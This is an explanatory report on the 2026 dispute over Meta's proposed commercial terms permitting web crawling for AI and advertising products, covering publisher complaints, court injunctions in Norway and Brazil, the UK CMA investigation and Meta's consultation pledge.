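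*Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Ross had also asked for a licence and been turned down. Thomson Reuters cited the refusal as evidence of bad faith, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. But in summarising why Ross lost, Montgomery-Reeves relied on its plan to compete with Westlaw and the similar purpose of its copying.

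The clause covered creating accounts on other companies' sites, so Meta also had a non-copyright reason to seek permission. The clause therefore does not show that Meta thinks training requires a licence.

Pallante's complaint about compulsion is stronger. A book publisher that promotes a novel on Instagram gets an audience for that novel, while the clause could have covered everything on the publisher's website. Contract and competition law determine whether Meta may demand that exchange, regardless of what Meta believes about fair use.

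## The three-week delay and the other pressure on Meta

On 23 October, the day after the Alliance sent its letter, Meta moved the effective date of the new terms from 30 October to 20 November. The letter was probably not the main reason, since the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had met Meta about the terms two days earlier, and publishers and advertisers were already asking regulators in London and Brussels to suspend them. Pressure grew over the next two weeks as two US senators objected and courts in Norway and Brazil blocked the terms.

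According to *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026), a Meta spokesperson told Reuters by email that the company wanted more time to explain to its partners "what's changing and what's not". Meta would also explain how it used crawlers and make clear that site owners could still use robots.txt. The delay covered both the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms.

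Meta delayed the terms but did not change their wording. Its stated reason implied that publishers had misunderstood the text, not that the text needed correcting. For several hours after the announcement, Meta's UK preview page still gave businesses an effective date of 30 October. A local newspaper with a Facebook Page had three more weeks to decide whether to accept the same terms or leave.

The European Publishers Council, a group of large media companies, repeated its criticism after the announcement. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, told Reuters that keeping a business page "should not confer general rights over a publisher's website and archive". She wanted Meta to get separate, express permission for any use beyond the service a publisher had requested, similar to the opt-in in the Alliance's letter.

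### Complaints before the delay

Publishers' groups began objecting within days of Nieman Lab's 15 October report. The European Publishers Council raised concerns that week, and the German newspaper and magazine associations, BDZV and MVFP, objected early the next week, according to *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). By 21 October, British politicians were also calling on regulators to act before the terms took effect.

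The Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group of digital advertisers and publishers, filed complaints with the CMA and the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU. Reuters reported the complaints on 22 October, the date of the Alliance's letter. Tim Cowen, the group's co-founder, argued that many businesses had no real choice but to use Meta's services, and would have to sign away rights in their content "with no means of opting out". The Alliance made a similar argument in its letter to Zuckerberg, but the complaints went to authorities with the power to stop the terms.

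The group asked both authorities for interim measures, which are orders that suspend a company's conduct during an investigation. These are hard to obtain in the EU, which requires a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The CMA has a lower standard and can impose them to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest.

After meeting Meta on 21 October, the CMA described its discussions with the company as "urgent". The Commission said only that it would assess the complaint under its normal procedures. Meta repeated to Reuters its earlier assurances about advertising products and robots.txt.

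Other organisations added to the pressure that week. WAN-IFRA wrote to Meta on the same day as the Alliance. It has more than 20,000 members in 120 countries, Abu-Fadel reports. A centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, urged regulators to act before 30 October. The Alliance made no specific threat, but Coffey told Digiday that if Zuckerberg did not answer, "We're going to start having to make some decisions".

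### The senators' letters

According to Tameez, Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Zuckerberg at the end of October and asked him to withdraw the terms. Nieman Lab reported Schiff's letter on 27 October, under a headline that quoted him calling the terms "a gross abuse of Meta's power".

The senators' letters could not block a private contract, but objections from both parties made a hearing or a bill more likely, and Meta has a lot of other business before Congress. The senators also made the same demand as the Alliance, which had lobbied Congress a month earlier for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, so the Alliance may have had some influence on them.

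Pressure in the United States remained political. The Associated Press reported on 3 November, in an article republished by The Free Speech Center, that nobody appeared to have sued Meta over the terms there. Publishers in Norway and Brazil had already sued.

### The Norwegian injunction

Ten Norwegian media companies asked the Oslo District Court to stop the terms before they took effect, according to *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026). The applicants included the public broadcaster NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV 2 and the newspaper group Schibsted. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) coordinated the case. The Associated Press counted 180 companies, probably because the ten applicants are groups that own many titles.

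NRK published Tomter and Aasen (2026), *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten*, early on 27 October, and the court granted a temporary injunction the next day. ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) quotes the order, which prohibits Meta Platforms Ireland, the company's European subsidiary, from changing its commercial terms until a court has finally decided whether the change is lawful. The ban therefore has no fixed end date, and Meta could not have avoided it by postponing the terms.

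Applicants for a temporary injunction in Norway generally have to show that their claim is probably valid and that they need protection before the full case is heard. The court found that the media companies could lose control of their content (Skipperø, 2026, *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta*). It also ordered Meta to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs.

According to MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, the court accepted that Meta was dominant in the market concerned and that its new conditions were unreasonable. If she is right, the court accepted a version of the market power argument in the Alliance's letter. But Vindfeld was speaking for the winning side, and the court granted a temporary injunction before hearing the full case. Its view of the Norwegian market also would not settle whether Meta is dominant in the United States.

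MBL could take its industry to court as a group, an advantage the Alliance lacked. Its member newspapers account for about 97 percent of Norwegian newspaper circulation, and MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) emphasises that the industry acted collectively. Suing together also let publishers resist the terms without leaving Facebook and losing readers to one another.

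Meta responded to the ruling by saying it would talk thoroughly with the media before changing the terms. A spokesperson told NRK that the company wanted to do this the right way. MBL considered Meta's assurances insufficient.

### The Brazilian injunction

On 3 November Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of a São Paulo civil court granted a broader injunction. Three associations representing Brazil's newspapers (ANJ), radio and television broadcasters (ABERT) and magazines (ANER) had sued Meta. *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026), which describes the order, was written for ANJ, one of the winning parties.

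Dezem suspended part of the Commercial Terms and prohibited Meta from collecting or using the members' content without permission, including to develop or train AI. The prohibition does not depend on the new terms, so it would apparently still prevent Meta from collecting a Brazilian newspaper's articles if Meta relied on another justification, such as an exception in copyright law.

Meta must also keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working, and may not penalise them for refusing the new conditions. A Brazilian newspaper can therefore reject the crawling clause and keep its Facebook Page, which an American newspaper could not safely have done under Section 7. The Alliance's letter had asked Meta to separate the two, and a judge granted the Brazilian associations that separation, at least until the final judgment.

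The judge found signs of copyright infringement and of abuse in the contract. He set a fine of 1 million reais for each day that Meta disobeys, up to 100 million reais. Garcia (2026), in *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers’ permission*, reports that the order protects news outlets from penalties if they refuse.

ANJ describes the injunction as the first known anywhere that a coalition of media associations has won against the terms. The distinction is narrow, because the Norwegian companies had won theirs six days earlier in a case an association coordinated. Two days after the Brazilian ruling, Meta paused the terms everywhere.

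### The UK investigation

The CMA opened a formal investigation on 30 October, the day the terms were originally due to take effect. It is investigating under the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position in a way that may affect trade within the UK.

The CMA must first decide whether Meta is dominant in at least one relevant UK market. Broadly, a company is dominant if it can act without worrying much about how its competitors and customers will respond. The decision will depend largely on how the CMA defines the market. Meta would look very powerful in a market for reaching people through social media, but less so in one that included search engines. In 2025, search engines sent more traffic than Meta did to the US and UK news sites that Chartbeat measured.

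Dominance is not illegal in itself, so the CMA would then have to decide whether the terms abused it. The suspected abuse is imposing unfair trading conditions on businesses that rely on Meta to reach customers and audiences. Competition lawyers call this exploitative abuse, because the company harms its own customers directly. The CMA could find this kind of abuse without proving that Meta planned to drive newspapers out of business or build a rival news service. US antitrust law has no close equivalent, which helps explain why publishers took their competition case to European authorities and why the Alliance would have had a harder task at home.

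The investigation covers Meta's "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms", according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), so Meta could not end it just by pausing the new version. The CMA describes the subject of the investigation as the terms for businesses that use Meta's platforms and services. That is broad enough to include the Self-Serve Ad Terms, which already permit crawling, though the CMA does not name them.

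The CMA plans to gather information quickly from Meta and others from October 2026 to January 2027, though it calls these dates indicative. It could then close the case, or send Meta a statement of objections if it provisionally concluded that the company had broken the law. Meta could respond before any final decision. The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The CMA has made no finding against Meta. To open a case, it needs only reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. It also has not designated Meta under the UK's newer digital markets regime. Designation would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct in advance. CMA officials expect to put the next designation proposals to the board in spring 2027.

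Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*, reports that Meta told Reuters there were "no grounds" for an investigation. The company pointed to its commitment not to change the terms without consulting publishers, and welcomed the chance to explain its approach. This answer is somewhat persuasive for the revised terms, because nobody had yet accepted them, but it does not address the existing terms, which Meta was still applying.

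### The European Commission's position

The Commission did not go as far as the CMA. It discussed the proposed terms with Meta and welcomed the delay. A spokesperson, Sara Simonini, said the Commission was committed to making sure Meta followed EU law, and mentioned the ban on abusing a dominant position and the Digital Markets Act. The Act requires large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Meta, to offer fair terms to businesses on their social networks.

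The Digital Markets Act could make a case easier to bring, because the Commission would not have to prove dominance in each new case. The Commission had already used the law against Meta in April 2025, when it fined the company €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying and letting Meta combine their personal data for advertising.

Simonini also said that the Commission had written to some AI providers to ask for details of their training material. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, which could help publishers find out whether AI companies had trained on their articles. The providers that the Commission wrote to had not published these summaries. The Commission did not name the providers, so the request is not evidence that it acted against Meta.

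### What moved Meta

The order of events rules out some explanations for each of Meta's four retreats.

| Meta's step | Pressure that came before it | Pressure that came too late to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October: removed "train" | Nieman Lab's report and the first objections from publishers | The CMA's meeting with Meta; the Alliance's letter |
| 23 October: delayed the terms | Complaints to regulators; the CMA's meeting; the letter | Schiff's letter; the Norwegian lawsuit |
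| 28 October: promised to consult | All of the above, with Schiff's letter and the Norwegian lawsuit | The formal UK investigation; the Brazilian injunction |
| 5 November: paused the terms | All of the above, with both injunctions and the UK investigation | None of these |

The letter came shortly before the delay. Reuters reported the delay at 15:37 Brussels time on 23 October, which was 6:37 a.m. at Meta's headquarters in California. It seems more likely that Meta had started considering the delay earlier in the week, when the CMA was already involved, than that it decided overnight to postpone two contracts.

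The delay was also not what the Alliance wanted. Coffey had demanded withdrawal and a public answer by 26 October, and Meta gave her neither. The postponement was closer to the suspension that those who complained to regulators had requested.

The CMA states that Meta announced the delay "following active engagement with the CMA". This is the most direct evidence of a cause, but "following" establishes only the order of events, and a regulator has an interest in showing that its work gets results. Pressure from regulators may not fully explain the delay, because Meta did not limit it to Europe, as it had with earlier products such as Threads in 2023. This suggests either that Meta also cared about objections elsewhere or that it wanted to avoid running two versions of the contract.

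The letter fits the pledge of 28 October better. The Alliance had asked for talks about any future terms, and Meta promised a consultation, saying it had heard publishers' feedback. But many publishers' groups had objected by then, and a company that expects a competition case has good reason to attribute such a pledge to its partners' feedback rather than its regulators' questions. Schiff's letter and the Norwegian lawsuit had also become public the day before the pledge. The Norwegian ruling probably played no part, since Tameez places it after the pledge.

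Reuters judged on 28 October, in *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns* (2026), that the move "could stave off potential regulatory action". It had made the same judgement about the three-week delay five days earlier. This prediction about the effect of Meta's retreat does not establish Meta's motive. It proved wrong about the UK, where the CMA opened its investigation on 30 October. It may have been right about interim measures, because authorities had less need to suspend terms that Meta was no longer about to introduce.

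The injunctions could have influenced the 5 November pause, since Meta could no longer use the same contract in every country. But Meta had already said on 28 October that it would delay the terms again if the consultation ran past 20 November, so the pause was mostly what publishers had reason to expect.

Meta may also have given up little by retreating. Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, a publishers' group, told Digiday that the clause might be "tone-deaf overreach" by Meta's advertising business rather than a deliberate attempt to take content. If so, senior executives had no larger plan to defend when the objections reached them. Springer was less sure about the timing, because Meta had just released Muse and he had seen bot traffic rise quickly afterwards.

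## What Meta pledged and how the consultation works

On 28 October Andy Stone wrote on X that Meta had heard publishers' feedback and did "not plan to make policy changes" before consulting the industry. This statement committed Meta to very little, but the company has acted on it by pausing the new terms on 5 November and announcing a three-stage consultation on 18 November. Publishers will be able to comment on a revised draft before it takes effect, but Meta will decide its contents.

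### The wording of the pledge

Stone's phrase "do not plan to" describes an intention, so the statement could have been true when Stone made it even if Meta changed its mind a week later. Some journalists reported the pledge more firmly, as if Stone had written "will not". Bell (2026), in *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows*, wrote that the company "won't make" policy changes until it consults publishers. Editor and Publisher's *Meta pledges to consult publishers before finalizing its new terms*, a reprint of Nieman Lab's report, opens with the news that Meta "will complete" a consultation before introducing the terms.

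Stone did not define "policy changes" either. The post began with "our proposed ads and business terms update", so it clearly covered the Commercial Terms and the advertising terms, but it may not cover Meta's developer documentation, which explains which of the company's crawlers follow robots.txt. Meta could rewrite that page without changing its contracts, and to a publisher that depends on robots.txt, this would matter as much as a change to the terms.

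Stone did not say how long the "full consultation" would last, what Meta would disclose or whether it would answer objections. English public law sets a stricter standard for consultation, the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body has to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, explain them well enough for people to respond, allow adequate time, and consider the responses conscientiously. These principles do not apply to private companies, so Meta could fall well short of them and still say it had consulted fully.

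Meta promised to consult "industry groups and leaders". The News/Media Alliance is an industry group, but Stone did not name it or specify an industry. The terms also apply to shops, charities and advertisers, whose associations might have no objection to crawling. Stephen Beale, the steampunk editor who first published the crawling clause, would probably not count as an industry leader. A local newspaper with a Facebook Page would probably be left out too, unless a trade association speaks for it.

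Stone promised a further delay only if the talks ran long, writing that the consultation "could extend beyond November 20, in which case we'd delay implementation". That date was 23 days away. If Meta had finished its talks by then, it could have introduced the terms on schedule without breaking the pledge. It could also have listened to every objection and kept the crawling clause unchanged, because Stone promised nothing about the outcome.

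### What force a post on X has

Meta gave Reuters a company statement with almost the same wording as the post, so it could not easily dismiss the post as one employee's opinion. But the promise does not appear in the existing Commercial Terms, under which a business that disagrees with an update should "stop all access or use" of Meta's products for business purposes. ConductAtlas has found similar provisions on 284 platforms. Meta therefore kept an ordinary contractual power to change its terms and has no contractual duty to consult anyone first.

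US courts sometimes enforce a promise that is not part of a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles her former boyfriend had made of her. Yahoo's director of communications told her the company would take care of it, but for about two months it did not. The Ninth Circuit let her pursue a claim based on that promise, so a statement from a communications executive can have legal consequences. The court also required the promise to be clear enough to serve as a contract offer, and noted that a company can avoid liability by making clear that it does not intend to be bound.

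Publishers would have a harder case than Barnes, because she had a specific promise about her own problem, while Stone described Meta's plans to the public. A publisher would also have to show how it relied on the post, such as by abandoning preparations to leave Facebook. Even then, it might recover little. In *Kajima v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a builder that had been wrongly denied a public contract recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not the profit it would have made.

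The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has done so against Meta. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. Those promises concerned what Facebook was doing with people's data. A statement about a company's plans is harder to prove false, because the Commission would need evidence that the company never intended to carry them out.

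Putting a promise into the contract would help, though not permanently. In February 2009 Facebook adopted terms that seemed to let it keep users' content forever, then restored the old version within days of a public outcry. It later added a rule that user votes on proposed changes to the terms would be binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish this voting system. About 88 percent of voters opposed the change, but only some 668,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and Facebook went ahead.

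Heer responded sardonically to Stone's earlier assurance that the terms were not about news sites, writing that readers could prefer Meta's "tweeted word" to its legal permissions if they trusted Meta enough. That describes the legal position fairly, but the pledge of 28 October has some practical force because Meta has relied on it. When the CMA opened its investigation, Meta cited its commitment to consult as a reason there were no grounds for one, and breaking the pledge would weaken that defence.

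Meta's promise could also become binding through the CMA. Under the Competition Act 1998, a company under investigation can offer formal commitments, which the CMA can enforce in court if it accepts them. Meta settled an investigation into Facebook Marketplace this way in 2023, agreeing to let competing advertisers opt out of having Meta use their advertising data to improve that service. A commitment not to use publishers' articles without a separate agreement would be similar, at least in the UK.

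### Conflicting reports and the pause of 5 November

Journalists interpreting the same statement disagreed on 28 October about whether Meta had delayed the terms. Reuters reported that Meta was "indefinitely delaying" them, while Bell, writing for the technology site Engadget, reported that Meta was only considering a delay.

Reuters treated Meta's expectation of long talks as a decision to postpone the terms indefinitely, since Meta gave no new date. Bell kept to the conditional wording, which more accurately reflected Meta's announcement. Reuters better predicted what would happen, because Meta could hardly consult publishers around the world in 23 days. According to 日本時事新聞, the CMA also understood that Meta had halted the rollout of the terms to consult trade bodies. By 2 November the trade site Social Media Today was also calling the delay indefinite (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta delays commercial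 terms update indefinitely*).

Because the reports disagreed, a newspaper that relied on Reuters could have stopped preparing for 20 November, while one that relied on Engadget would have thought it still had about three weeks to decide whether to close its Page.

On 5 November, Meta announced in a Business Help Center notice, quoted by Tameez, that the updates were paused and "will not take effect on November 20, 2026". This time Meta attached no condition. The notice covers the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms.

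The existing versions of all four remain in force, including, as Southern pointed out, the permission to crawl advertisers' sites. Stone promised only to consult on changes, so his pledge does not help newspapers that have already granted that permission.

Meta has not withdrawn the proposals, but a spokesperson told Nieman Lab that it was "pausing the changes" and would "take our time to get this right", which implies that it still intends to make some changes. The notice refers to consulting "stakeholders", where Stone had written "industry groups and leaders". The new word is broad enough to include regulators and small businesses, but it does not entitle any particular group to take part.

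On the same day, Meta took down the preview of the proposed Commercial Terms. This avoided some confusion, since the terms were no longer about to take effect, but it meant that publishers entering a consultation on the wording had to work from copies that they or journalists had kept.

### The three stages of the consultation

Meta published its plan for the consultation on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the company attributed the pause to concerns from news organisations and others about how the proposed terms would apply to its web crawlers, and expected to revise the proposals after deeper consultation. In October, Meta had wanted more time to explain terms it thought people had misunderstood. By mid-November it accepted that the terms needed changes, a larger concession than the delay.

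Meta is first asking what people object to and which issues matter most. It has begun briefings and discussions with news organisations in different countries and regions, and with international trade bodies. In these meetings it has explained how its crawlers work and what products it hopes future changes to the terms will allow. It expects the discussions to continue for several months.

The subject of the briefings is in some tension with Meta's claim in October that nothing about its crawling would change. If Meta needs new terms for certain products, it presumably wants to do something that the existing terms do not clearly allow. That could be consistent with Stone's explanation about product information, since a shopping feature might need permission to check prices on shops' websites. It could also mean AI tools that draw on articles. Publishers in the briefings may know which, but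 it is not clear from Meta's public plan.

Meta will then review its original wording in light of the comments. It has not identified the clauses it intends to change, so publishers do not know whether it is reconsidering the crawling permission as a whole or only clarifying the wording. 日本時事新聞 says Meta will do the redrafting without publishers. The plan includes no commitment to publish their comments or to give reasons for rejecting them.

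In early 2027 Meta plans to return to news organisations, other interested parties and regulators to discuss the revised draft. It will also prepare a document explaining the terms. Meta calls this stage further dialogue "before implementation", so it evidently expects the process to end with new terms. It has not said whether it would revise the terms again if publishers objected.

If Meta keeps the phrase "advertising and business products" in the contract but says in the explanatory document that the phrase excludes consumer chatbots, a publisher could use the document in a later dispute to argue for that narrower reading. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence from outside a contract to show what its words meant, provided the words could reasonably have that meaning. The publisher could not use the document to add a promise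 that the contract lacked, such as a limit on how long Meta may keep an article.

After the discussions, Meta will announce the final terms in advance and give businesses time to review them, as it usually does. It has set no date. In October it gave about four weeks' notice, counting from 2 October, when Beale saw the announcement, to the original effective date of 30 October. Unlike in October, publishers' associations should have seen a draft before the next announcement.

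Judged by the Gunning principles, Meta's plan does fairly well on time. Several months should be enough for an association to ask its members what they want, which the three weeks before 20 November were not. Meta is also consulting before it has settled the revised text, although it wrote and announced the original without publishers. The plan does worse on information. 日本時事新聞 notes that Meta's post did not explain what the original proposals would have allowed it to do with news sites, so anyone outside the briefings has to rely on the letter, the press and the CMA for that. Only the new draft will show whether Meta considers the responses conscientiously.

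Meta also repeated in the post that it follows robots.txt as set out in its developer documentation, but that documentation allows two of the five crawlers it lists to disregard the file in some circumstances. Meta also asks site owners there to use industry-standard methods such as robots.txt "rather than non-standard formats like NoAI tags", which are labels asking AI companies not to use a page. Publishers that have relied on these tags cannot assume that Meta will respect them.

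The consultation overlaps with the CMA's investigation, so Meta will be rewriting the terms while the CMA questions it about them. The CMA is concerned that businesses might be unable to choose whether and how Meta uses their content. Clearer wording about crawlers would not remove that concern if businesses still had to accept the crawling to have an account.

Publishers in Norway and Brazil will enter the talks with court orders already protecting them, but members of the News/Media Alliance have no such order. Their main source of pressure in Washington is the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which may lapse with the current Congress before Meta presents its new text.

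### How publishers responded

WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, sent Zuckerberg another open letter on 29 October, the day after the pledge. Katz (2026) reported in *News Publishers Demand Meta Stop Using Their Content Without Permission* that WAN-IFRA wanted publishers to be able to stop Meta from collecting content from their websites and still keep their access to Facebook and Instagram. Katz also reported that the industry was asking for enforceable safeguards and would not accept assurances alone that Meta would consider its concerns.

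MBL, the Norwegian association whose members had just won an injunction, still wanted more from Meta. Its chief executive, Randi Øgrey, set out three demands, which The Free Speech Center reprints from the Associated Press:

- Meta should commit in the new terms to respecting publishers' reservations against scraping.
- Meta should use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary agreement that includes payment.
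- Meta should not marginalise publishers on its social platforms if they refuse the new terms.

The AAP also demanded that Meta drop the terms. It published its statement on 28 October, just over an hour after Bell's article appeared, and may have prepared it before Stone's post. The Movement for an Open Web, which had complained to the CMA, called Meta's retreat and the UK investigation a "significant win", but Tim Cowen warned that technology companies would keep "throwing their weight around" unless regulators intervened quickly.

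Reuters, the Associated Press and Tameez quote no reaction from the News/Media Alliance in their reports of the pledge and the pause. The Alliance had already set out its conditions in the letter. It continued to promote the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require Meta to disclose some of what the Alliance had asked it to explain.

The publishers' groups agree that a business should be able to refuse crawling and keep its account, but their demands would not all protect a publisher that does nothing. The News/Media Alliance asked for an opt-in, under which Meta could not use the contract to justify crawling until a publisher agreed. Katz describes WAN-IFRA's demand as a right to block the collection. If Meta met that demand with an opt-out, a local newspaper would grant permission by default until someone there found the setting. Small publishers without lawyers or technical staff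 would gain much more from the Alliance's version.

The Norwegian demands are more specific. MBL asked for payment, but only for journalism used in AI products. The Alliance did not include payment in its list of subjects for discussion. Meta could accept MBL's demand and still collect prices and stock levels for its advertisements. If the clause was about products for sale, as Stone wrote in October, Meta would give up little by agreeing. A refusal would suggest that Meta wanted to keep the option of using articles in AI products without a separate deal.

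MBL's demand about marginalisation addresses a problem that an opt-in would not solve. Meta could let a newspaper refuse the crawling and keep its Page, but then show its posts to fewer people. The newspaper would struggle to prove this, because Facebook's ranking changes for many reasons and publishers cannot inspect it. The concern is realistic because Facebook has reduced the visibility of news before, although there is no evidence that Meta plans to punish publishers this way. A clause forbidding it would need a way to check compliance, such as an independent audit of the ranking system.

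The demand that Meta respect "reservations" may also cover more than robots.txt. The EU copyright directive lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, by reserving their rights. Its explanatory text mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as ways to do this. A publisher might have reserved its rights in a form that Meta's crawlers do not check. Meta and the publishers would have to agree on which forms of reservation count.

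### The letter's requests and the results so far

By early December Meta had granted parts of several requests in the letter, but it had not agreed to the separate opt-in, which would do the most to let publishers refuse. The request to withdraw the terms is the hardest to judge. Publishers got the immediate protection they wanted because the terms did not take effect on 30 October, but Meta only paused the proposals and still intends to introduce a revised version.

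Meta answered publicly two days after the Alliance's deadline, and Stone addressed the answer to publishers in general. The three-week delay came in time, but Meta did not respond to the Alliance's demands when it announced the delay.

Paywalls remain the largest gap in what Meta has disclosed. Neither its documentation nor its reported plan for the consultation covers logins. Companies could say publicly whether their crawlers respect paywalls. According to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese government code asks generative AI companies to disclose this, along with the crawlers' names and purposes and whether they respect instructions such as robots.txt.

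The table compares the News/Media Alliance's requests with Meta's actions up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means the answer depends on the revised draft or on information Meta has not made public.

| Request in the letter | What Meta has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the revised Commercial Terms before 30 October | Postponed them on 23 October and paused them on 5 November; plans a revised version | Partly met |
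| Respond publicly by 26 October | Issued the pledge on 28 October, without addressing the Alliance | Not met |
| Discuss future changes with the Alliance and publishers | Began talks with news organisations and international trade bodies; the Alliance's part in them is not public | Partly met |
| Specify which products would use scraped content, and for what purposes | Described planned products in briefings, but not in its public plan | Partly met |
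| Let publishers opt in to scraping separately from having a business account | Has announced no separate opt-in | Not met |
| Specify which crawlers and other bots it would use | Explained its crawlers in briefings and lists five in its documentation; has not ruled out others | Partly met |
| Ensure respect for robots.txt | Repeated that it follows the file as its documentation describes, with exceptions for two crawlers | Partly met |
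| Ensure respect for registration walls and paywalls | Declined in October to tell Nieman Lab whether it would bypass paywalls; has announced no commitment since | Unknown |
| Put its commitments into the terms | Plans a revised draft and a separate explanatory document | Unknown |
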